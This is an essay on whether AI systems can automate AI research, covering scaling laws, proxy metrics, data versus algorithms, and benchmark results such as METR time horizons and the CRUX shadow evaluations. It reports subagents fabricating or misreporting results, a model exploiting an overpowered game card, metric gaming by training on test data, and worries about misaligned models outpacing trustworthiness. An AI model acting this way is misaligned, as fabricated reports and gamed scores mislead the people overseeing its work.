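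In August, Patel gave scaling laws, the formulas that predict how loss falls as models, data and computing power grow, as a hard case. Finding them takes more than lowering a small model's loss. Someone has to decide that the relationship is worth studying, plan a family of training runs and work out how to compare them, and the benefit comes only when a later, larger model trains better. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, since anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thinks AIs are more likely to lack a feel for the details of experiments than some deep insight. This only partly answers Patel, because an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to come up with. Patel also wondered whether the shallow ideas would run out by 2030, and Greenblatt agreed that they might.

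### Four proxies

Patel gives four examples of verifiable proxies for general progress. They differ a lot in cost and in how easily a model or a company could raise the score without making a better AI.

**Loss on held-out text** measures how well a model predicts writing that it hasn't trained on:

*loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual fragment)*

Here *N* is the number of fragments. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Calculating the loss takes very little computation once the model has been trained, but training it takes a lot.

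The simplest way to cheat is to train on the test text, or on near copies of it. OpenAI tests its models on unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss on this code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to adopt this kind of loss as a shared measure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. But a company could improve its score on code by adding similar code to its training data, without making its models better at anything else. Loss is also a poor measure of progress in the later stages of training, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's work without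 improving its predictions of held-out text.

**Speed at mastering an unfamiliar video game** measures sample efficiency, and a trial requires only the computing needed to play. Patel and Greenblatt discussed turning this into a research task in which a model builds a small AI that improves as it plays one game. The easiest way to cheat would be to practise on thousands of similar games, until the "unseen" one contains little that is new. A game also stops being unseen once developers tune their systems on it, so a company that relies on this measure needs a steady supply of new games.

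**Working out general relativity from texts written before 1700** is meant to measure scientific discovery, but it is by far the least practical of the four. Every trial needs a new model pretrained on a small historical corpus, and a single modern preface or footnote could leak the answer. Even a perfectly clean corpus would include Newton's mechanics but not the electromagnetic theory, the curved geometry or the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that helped physicists reach relativity, so an AI might fail for lack of evidence. If every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no successes to reward, so developers would need to give credit for partial steps, which would make the measure much less objective.

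**The number of open mathematical problems solved** measures research-level reasoning. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, although finding one may take days of computing. The count depends heavily on the choice of problems. Patel recalls that when AIs began solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, people suspected that nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that similar solutions were already in print. A system could raise its count by looking for neglected problems, which is a useful skill but not the same as research-level reasoning.

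Loss is the only one of the four measures that researchers can calculate for every training run with almost no extra compute. The other three are better suited to occasional checks of whether a lower loss reflects real progress.

### Does progress come from data or from better models?

In August, Patel leaned towards the view that most progress comes from experts writing new training material. If that were true, a cheap score for model designs would be worth much less. He then ran a pretraining experiment with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that used somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing.

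Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* matched each year from 2019 to 2025 with a published model recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered changes to the network, the optimiser and the training settings. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered with the help of a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The study trained new models using combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

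To compare two versions, they worked out how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

*compute multiplier = computing needed by the old version / computing needed by the new version*

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Data therefore produced roughly three times the gain that model recipes did. The two gains looked mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But together the two changes reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 15, not the 44 they would have reached if their savings multiplied. So Greenblatt seems right that improvements stack, but seems to overstate how much.

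The result seems to count against automation. An earlier essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that even reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made pretrained models good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts.

Patel nevertheless thinks the finding favours automation, because researchers improved the data mostly by filtering web text and generating synthetic text, which required knowledge of machine learning but not of law or medicine. Greenblatt had made much the same point before the experiment. He would call the improvement from one web collection to the next algorithmic progress, because someone with a few processors can train a model on each version and compare the results, as an automated researcher could too.

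The experiment supports this for filtering but doesn't test synthetic text. Most of the collections are selected from the same web archive, so there is a limit to what better selection can achieve. The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Better data for reinforcement learning often means RL environments, which AI companies pay experts a lot to help design.

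How much those experts matter is still disputed. Greenblatt guesses that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and thinks environments have improved mainly because researchers now know what to build and have AIs to help build it. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that something can be indispensable even if it is a small share of spending. But Greenblatt's claim is about which input is holding progress back, and that depends more on whether companies could easily manage with less of it. Greenblatt guesses that removing the last couple of doublings of expert data would make little difference.

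### Tasks that a model can check for itself

A cheap score is more useful for some tasks than for others. In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes a class of software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. A typical example is writing a faster replacement for an existing program. An AI can run both programs on thousands of inputs, time them, compare the outputs and fix any differences. It doesn't need a clever plan, because most of the work is small corrections.

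In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That was around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, when he had expected it to be only about four times longer. In his own trials on two very large software projects, the AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low.

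He attributes the gap to two benefits of checkability. It gives the company a reward signal during training, and it lets the AI notice its own mistakes while working, so a bad decision wastes some time but doesn't ruin the project. An AI that can always notice and repair its errors has no obvious limit on the length of task it can finish.

Some tasks can be scored in training but not checked by the AI while it does them. For example, a company with records of a hundred expensive experiments can train a model to predict their results and score every prediction, but for a new experiment the model has no result to check its prediction against. Greenblatt thinks AIs are much worse at tasks like this than at tasks they can check for themselves. He thinks the gap in performance between tasks like this and ones that are hard to check even in training is much smaller.

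This weakens premise 2, because a company can have a good score to train on and still miss most of the benefit. Greenblatt thinks that not much current AI research clearly belongs to his favourable class. The clear cases are building well-specified internal tools, writing a fast version of a precisely described network, and testing prompts against a benchmark that takes little compute. Speeding up a full-size training run doesn't clearly belong, because only an experiment that takes a lot of compute can show whether the change was safe. He is unsure about processing data and building RL environments, which matter most here because Patel's argument depends on automating data processing and Nesov's depends on automating the building of RL environments. When Greenblatt gave his system a hard but easily checked research task, it made roughly a week's progress at most, largely because it was poor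 at finding and choosing ideas.

He still expects a speed-up, because much progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that a fast engineer with ordinary judgment could do. In the August debate he went further, arguing that AI companies can train models on many small research tasks, such as training a GPT-2-sized network on eight processors. He expects much of the skill to carry over to larger projects. The companies could also plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward the model for finding it. Bugs are a major reason experiments fail, and a small run is often enough to expose one.

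### Does a small gain survive at scale?

A score that takes little compute to measure can mislead in two ways. A gain may fail to *transfer*, meaning it shows up in a small training run but not in a large one. Or the score may lack *validity*, meaning it rises without any gain in what we want to improve.

Whether findings transfer to larger runs matters because the cheap runs are so small. The largest in Patel and Han's experiment used about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which takes roughly an hour on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as many. Greenblatt estimates that Claude Mythos took over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, so the same eight processors would need more than three thousand years to train it.

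Some improvements don't appear at all in small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few changes that help more as training grows. Patel and Han say that several changes in their recipes also help more at larger scale. They argue that much of the research on model design has gone into keeping very large runs from breaking down, and experiments on small models don't measure that benefit.

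Other changes that improve small models may make large ones worse. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text. A large model would have to repeat that small selection dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on more text of lower average quality. A researcher who relied on the small run would therefore choose the wrong data for the large model.

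When Patel asked which part of AI research was hardest to verify, Greenblatt picked decisions about large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. A company can reduce the problem by testing a change at several sizes and extrapolating, which is what scaling laws are for, or by training smaller flagship models more often. Greenblatt thinks companies have done the latter, and that it partly explains why a million tokens of output cost about $30 from GPT-4 and only $50 from Mythos. Both remedies either use more computing or reduce the quality of the final model, but they replace a few large gambles with many smaller tests. Having to check that small-scale results transfer to large models therefore makes AI research more expensive to score, but not impossible.

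### Does the score track what one wants?

More computing power doesn't fix an invalid measure. Replying to Patel on X, Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a metric that resists gaming before anyone can optimize it. Wu calls this "most of the game of making AGI" because it requires making fuzzy concepts exact, and a wrong definition takes a lot of work to fix later. Wu thinks Patel skips this hard part by assuming that AI will automate the data.

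Patel and Han ran into the problem themselves. They couldn't use loss to compare their models, because they were changing the training text, and any fixed test text would favour models trained on something similar. They used the multiple-choice benchmarks instead. By that measure the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, was much worse than the older text from Reddit links. They think the benchmarks simply didn't reward most of what it contained. An automated researcher with the same score to maximise would have thrown out the code and the law. The two measures also disagreed about one of the model recipes, which did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks in the largest runs but better on held-out loss. (That may have been noise.)

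Patel replies to Wu that good metrics exist, above all loss, which he considers the basis of progress in pretraining and not just a stand-in for it. He also argues that learning algorithms are general. Researchers designed the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Reasoning models first succeeded at school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then proved useful in many other areas. If intelligence is general, a real improvement should show up in many measures at once.

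Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* explains why a narrow measure might be enough. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero can master either game. An automated researcher could therefore discover an algorithm by working on a few measurable tasks, and other people could use it for different ones. Famous examples make this look easier than it is, because people remember the transformer and forget the tricks that only helped with translation. A company can screen out such tricks by testing each new algorithm on several unrelated tasks, since a trick that exploits one benchmark is unlikely to work on all of them.

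This answers Wu better for algorithms than for rewards. AlphaZero could learn Go because Go has rules and a winner. A company can apply a better reinforcement learning method to contract negotiation, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a good negotiation. Patel expects automated research to produce AIs that learn from a few messy examples, as people do, which would reduce the need for such specifications.

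Until then, automated researchers are likely to favour work that can be scored. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that AIs doing AI research would do this by default. He fears a spiral in which misaligned models use RLVR to get better at running RLVR, while qualities that nobody has found a way to score, including whether the models can be trusted, fall behind.

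## Is AI research itself long professional work? What experiments show

AI research closely fits the definition of long professional work. A project can last months while its goals shift, and it may take a year to tell whether the central idea was good. This leads to the strongest conceptual objection to the argument. If AI systems can't do long professional work, and AI research is such work, then they can't do AI research and so can't improve themselves. Premise 3 would undermine premises 1 and 2, and self-improvement would arrive with the automation of other professions, or after it.

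The objection assumes that an AI has to do research roughly as people do. One reply is that self-improvement needs only the routine part of the research, such as Nesov's loop of building tasks and repairing training runs. People can keep choosing the questions, or perhaps nobody has to choose them very well, because most progress comes from work that AI companies already understand.

Another reply is that many cheap, scored trials can replace judgment. Suppose one in 20 of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 200 of an AI's. If a trial costs $10, the AI spends $2,000 on trials for each success and the researcher spends $200. The $1,800 difference is no more than a few days of the researcher's salary. If a trial costs $100,000, the researcher's better judgment saves $18 million per success. The forum post *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* similarly separates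 simple optimisation from original ideas that take many resources to verify. It predicts that AI will contribute little to the latter while its research taste is worse than people's and laboratories are short of computing power, not ideas.

We can test each reply separately. Researchers can measure how much routine help is worth by giving people a better AI assistant and seeing how much sooner they get the same result. They can test whether trials can replace judgment by giving agents a clear score, plenty of computing power and a problem that needs a new method. Testing the objection requires a task in which nobody supplies a score. Failure on that task would be evidence against self-improvement only if the companies' progress depends on that kind of research.

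### Research tasks with a score

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark collects results from benchmarks that each cover part of a researcher's job. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code behind a published paper, gets it running and answers questions about the output. The best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

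PostTrainBench is closer to self-improvement, because the agent trains another language model. The agent gets one of four small pretrained models (the largest have 4 billion weights), one of seven tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and health, and a fixed amount of time to raise the model's score on that test. The human baseline is the version of that model its developers trained and released. In April 2026 the best agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 25% to 28%, and the developers' versions averaged 51%.

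Clark describes this as about half of the human improvement. These are final scores, though, so if the untrained models scored above zero, the agents' share of the improvement was smaller. The developers also had far more time and computing power, but they were training one model for many uses, while each agent only had to prepare for one test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several longer experiments in which agents beat the human baseline. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search through many training configurations for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. A program can score every attempt on training speed and model quality, so the speedrun is close to an ideal case for running many trials instead of relying on judgment.

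In another experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave a team of agents an AI safety problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face the same problem when they supervise AIs more capable than themselves. A researcher gave the agents a direction to start from. The agents worked in parallel, and a program scored their methods by how well the strong model performed after training. Their methods beat the ones designed by people, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the human comparison was limited. Clark adds that the experiment was small and that the result doesn't yet carry over to a production model.

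In both cases, people had already chosen the problem and how to score the results. This matters little to someone who thinks routine work is enough, because people could keep making those choices for every project, but it matters more to someone who expects AI research to run without people.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how much a better model helps researchers. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious score, but it shows that a newer model can save a researcher a lot of time even when a person remains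 in charge.

### METR's results of November 2026

METR updated its time horizons in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

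The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

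A bigger concern is that the horizons may not describe the work that researchers really do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. The comparison uses the 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Naam estimates the horizons that METR's method would give for the same models, based on their scores on a general index of capabilities. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with a horizon of 33 hours on benchmark tasks would have a horizon of about one hour on real work.

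Naam's ratios are rough, because they depend on converting one index into another and because some of the tasks staff set may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the ratios are several times too high, real research is much harder for AI than the benchmark suggests. This is a problem for the view that routine work is enough, since much routine laboratory work is also messy and poorly specified.

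Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a low level. METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

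### Two research projects without a score

AI systems have already written papers that passed peer review. One of three manuscripts by AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

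Kirgis and colleagues of the CRUX project therefore tried "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the main research question of a good paper that isn't public yet and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. The team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, credits the idea to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute.

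The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, "Personas", asks whether a language model's stable patterns of behaviour can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second, "TabPFN", concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy actually drops, and to show why it works for this kind of model in particular.

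Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had $3,000 of model credit, a separate budget for computing, a virtual machine, access to the web and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. After both agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", the team extended the deadline from five days to six.

The authors of the original papers rejected both results and were confident in doing so:

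| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The Personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more widely, a result its grader thought potentially interesting.

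The TabPFN agent went wrong after its first ideas failed. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed an alarm that ignored the model's internals. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

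From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

1. The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They weren't creative in responding to problems with the research design. When a reviewer attacked the basis of an experiment, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat.
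3. They didn't back out of dead ends. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither started again, although they could have handed the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.
4. They managed their resources badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.
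5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran to a tenth page when the limit was nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The last two failures look fixable. A program can count pages and dollars, so companies could train models to respect such limits or build the checks into the software around the model. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, cites experts who think tighter control of the agents would solve part of the problem. The other three failures support the objection much more strongly. They also count against the idea that more trials would have been enough, because the agents had the budget for many more experiments but didn't run them.

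After the pilot runs, the team tried to improve the software by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs and asking it to rewrite the agents' instructions and tools so that the failures wouldn't recur. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. By contrast, the company Weco reports that AI agents beat experts at improving the tools and instructions of an automated research system when each change had a benchmark score. The two jobs are similar, except that Fable 5 had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped.

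### Could an AI reviewer supply the score?

The agents did have one form of feedback, from their own reviewer, which read the drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted any. It raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both about the same weight.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a program able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. If AI reviewers are already good enough, open-ended research could become a task with a score, and the objection would be much weaker. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer has good judgment or just rejects everything. A useful next test would mix good papers with bad ones and check whether the reviewer ranks them as experts do. An agent trained against such a reviewer would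 also learn to exploit its weaknesses, as models do with other graders.

### How far the CRUX results reach

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to check whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for testing the best one. It did improve on the earlier agent by finding and using a dataset with real changes in it.

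Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also released the reviews and the material from the runs that they could make public, so that others can check their interpretation of the failures. The core team sees a lack of creativity in those failures, while some coauthors see poor logic or a fixation on early ideas.

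The human authors also had much more time and computing power. The team argues that this made little difference, since the graders mainly criticised the choice of experiments and data, and the Claude agents never used up their own time or computing power. That seems right for these agents, but a better researcher might have needed more than six days, so the setup could understate what a stronger model would achieve with a longer project.

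Newer models have since replaced both tested models. The team couldn't use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Until then, the best evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test.

### A new method, with a score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents an open-ended problem whose solution a program can score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked recent frontier models, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to find their own innovation that improved training as much as SDPO. The agents spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments. Their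 best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement.

This tests whether trials can replace judgment more directly than anything in CRUX does. The agents only had to raise a number, and they still fell far short, even though they didn't have to write well, please a reviewer or decide what would interest a conference.

The human standard is demanding, though. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a method that worked well enough to publish, and many human attempts to improve training presumably fail and are never published. An average researcher with the same budget might also achieve much less than SDPO did. The result covers only one innovation, and a company could run thousands of times as many trials as Owen and Bye paid for. It could also train its models on this kind of problem, as Lin and colleagues did on a smaller scale. So the result doesn't rule out replacing judgment with trials,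 but it shows that a few thousand dollars' worth of trials is not enough with current models.

### Does progress need open-ended research?

Kirgis and colleagues concede that their results may not settle how much AI can speed up AI research. Progress might not require fully automating projects like the two they chose, or the skills they tested might not be the ones that limit it. They say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores.

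Using NeurIPS papers adds to this uncertainty. A conference paper needs a new contribution and the kind of explanation that, as Patel noted, companies can do without. An agent could fail every shadow evaluation and still find many small improvements that a company would use. But someone at the company has to notice when a whole line of work isn't worth continuing, and the agents were particularly bad at that.

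Clark thinks most AI research is work of a kind AI can already do. He says the field occasionally gets an idea like the transformer, but mostly advances through "meat and potatoes" engineering, in which people make part of a working system larger and fix what breaks. Much of the rest is rerunning experiments with different settings, which an AI can choose. He gives a 60% or higher chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

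Clark doesn't think current AIs can invent radical new ideas, and he expects progress without such ideas to be slower. When he wrote, mathematics offered only modest evidence of AI creativity. In one project, a Gemini model attempted about 700 of Erdős's problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians found interesting. Since then, OpenAI's system has solved a Millennium Prize problem, which strengthens the case for AI creativity in mathematics. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark said he was very confident about further gains in engineering but that the evidence on contributions at the frontier of science was thin. The CRUX results are consistent with both claims.

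Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a member of the CRUX team, thinks the engineering is the smaller part of the job. In a 2025 note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, he asked readers whether they could split their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating them all would automate the job. He suspected that most would say no, and that jobs seem divisible in this way only when we don't know them well. The remaining work is whatever nobody can specify in advance, such as noticing that a task no longer needs doing.

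In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) applies this to software engineering. He divides the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. AI is speeding up the building, but building was only about a third of the work. If building took no time and nothing else changed, a project would go about 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan argues that the other two parts are, if anything, growing.

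He expects the same in AI research, with people spending less time building systems and more time evaluating them and deciding what to aim for. METR's experience supports this, since the models couldn't design useful evaluations.

Clark and Narayanan disagree more about what self-improvement requires than about current AIs. Narayanan accepts that an AI might soon build its successor by generating ideas, testing them automatically and keeping whatever works. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run) and agrees that it could greatly improve measurable qualities such as speed and efficiency. But he doubts that it would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Clark's forecast requires the search to keep finding improvements once people are no longer involved, but it doesn't require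 AI to replace all those people.

The line between work that people can specify and work that they can't also moves. Before the CRUX runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Coping with unexpected breakdowns seems like work that nobody can specify in advance, but the agents dealt with all of them except one bug in OpenClaw itself.

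## Why long professional work resists training, and how AI does at it now

Premise 3 is that there is no standard recipe for long professional work and no cheap way to score it. The premise rests on several separate obstacles, and spending money would remove some of them much sooner than others.

### What a company would need in order to train for a job

Most professional work leaves a result but no record of how people reached it. A finished logo doesn't show the drafts the designer rejected or the client's comments on them. According to Doubao (2026), an AI research site of the Chinese company ByteDance, even where data exists, it omits the trial and error by which experts get their results. A model trained on finished logos can learn what they look like but gets little practice in fixing a bad one. Software is an exception, because programmers usually store each change with a note about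 its purpose. AI companies can log their own experiments in just as much detail, so they have a better record of their own work than of anyone else's.

Much of the knowledge is also specific to a single firm or client. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who expected AI to take a long time. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel saw a key disagreement here. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for every small part of their job. The biologist can learn how her lab prepares its slides and later learn something else. Patel thinks it would not be worth building a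 custom pipeline for each such task in each lab.

That depends on the price. Suppose the biologist spends an hour a week on the dots and her time costs $50 an hour. At $10,000, the higher of Greenblatt's prices for an RL environment, the training loop takes about four years to pay for itself, and by then the lab may have changed its methods. At $100 it takes two weeks. So Patel's argument is strong as long as people build the loops, and much weaker if Nesov is right that AIs will soon build them. (Someone would still have to label the dots, and that would probably be the biologist.)

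Results that arrive late and have many causes are a harder problem to solve by spending more. Suppose a shop's sales vary by about 10% from quarter to quarter for reasons unrelated to the manager, and a good decision adds 1%. Averaging over *n* quarters reduces the noise to 10/√*n*%, so the effect is twice as large as the noise only after 400 quarters, or a century. A chain with 400 similar shops could get the same information in three months, but many decisions concern one firm at one time, and training on their results would mostly reward luck.

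Long practice runs take a lot of time, even when the result is clear. Patel notes in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that an agent may have to use a computer for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the task right. Many long tasks also involve waiting. An AI can fill in a tax form in seconds, but the client may need three days to find a receipt. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, but each round of training builds on the scores from the previous round, so a task that takes a month allows about twelve rounds a year. Simulated clients would remove the wait for replies if someone could make them realistic.

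### Will AI development be the first job to go?

The people who have the knowledge may also refuse to share it. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* uses this point to argue that AI development could be automated before other jobs. Its writer used to think it would obviously be the last, since an automated developer could automate all the others. The post argues that current methods need a lot of data, which takes time to collect even if an AI does the collecting, and that workers who fear for their jobs may stall for as long as they can. AI developers accept the risk to their own jobs and constantly automate whatever they can, and they know their own field best.

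The point about familiarity seems right, since nobody at an AI company knows how the biologist's lab prepares its slides. The point about reluctance is less convincing. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past projects from freelancers to build *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI on freelance work. They paid an average of $41 per sample, while the projects in the finished test had originally cost an average of $633. So some professionals will sell their past work for very little. But these freelancers sold the client's brief, the input files and the finished product, without a record of the steps in between. Banks and law firms also have more to protect than freelancers, because their methods and client files are a large part of what they sell.

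### Why a long memory isn't the same as practice

People get around several of these obstacles by learning as they work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says he had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his show. He rated the models five out of ten at rewriting transcripts and picking out clips, but he was more bothered that, unlike his human editors, they never got better.

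Models do learn something within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them its suggestions improve. The model loses this understanding of his taste when the session ends. One remedy is a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Another is to have the model summarise its work whenever the window fills.

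Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letters. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker after only reading them. No instructions would be good enough. Even in programming, where text captures most of what matters, he found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

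Text in the context window gives a model more information but doesn't change its weights. An AI editor can read in a note that the host dislikes slow openings, but learning how slow is too slow takes practice with feedback. Some long jobs don't need this kind of learning. If a capable stranger could take over halfway through after an hour with the notes, and the job would carry on smoothly, then good notes are enough and current methods may handle it. This may be true of translating a long manual, but it isn't true of managing a difficult client for a year.

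Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that tests whether models improve with practice by having them play a board game repeatedly and take notes between attempts. The testers chose a game that models are unlikely to have memorised, because it is obscure, and that needs very little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found little evidence of learning, with no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scores far below those of expert humans. By October, according to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Spotting the card was clever, but employers expect a new recruit to improve gradually and in all parts of the job.

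New versions of the models do improve quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than nine in ten runs of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, at its easiest setting. The best models six months earlier had trouble winning at all. At the hardest setting, today's models win at most 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players. So far, most of the lasting learning happens between releases, when a company trains the next model. This resembles Nesov's substitute for continual learning. It works for skills that the company knows about and chooses to train, so it doesn't teach a model the preferences of one podcast host.

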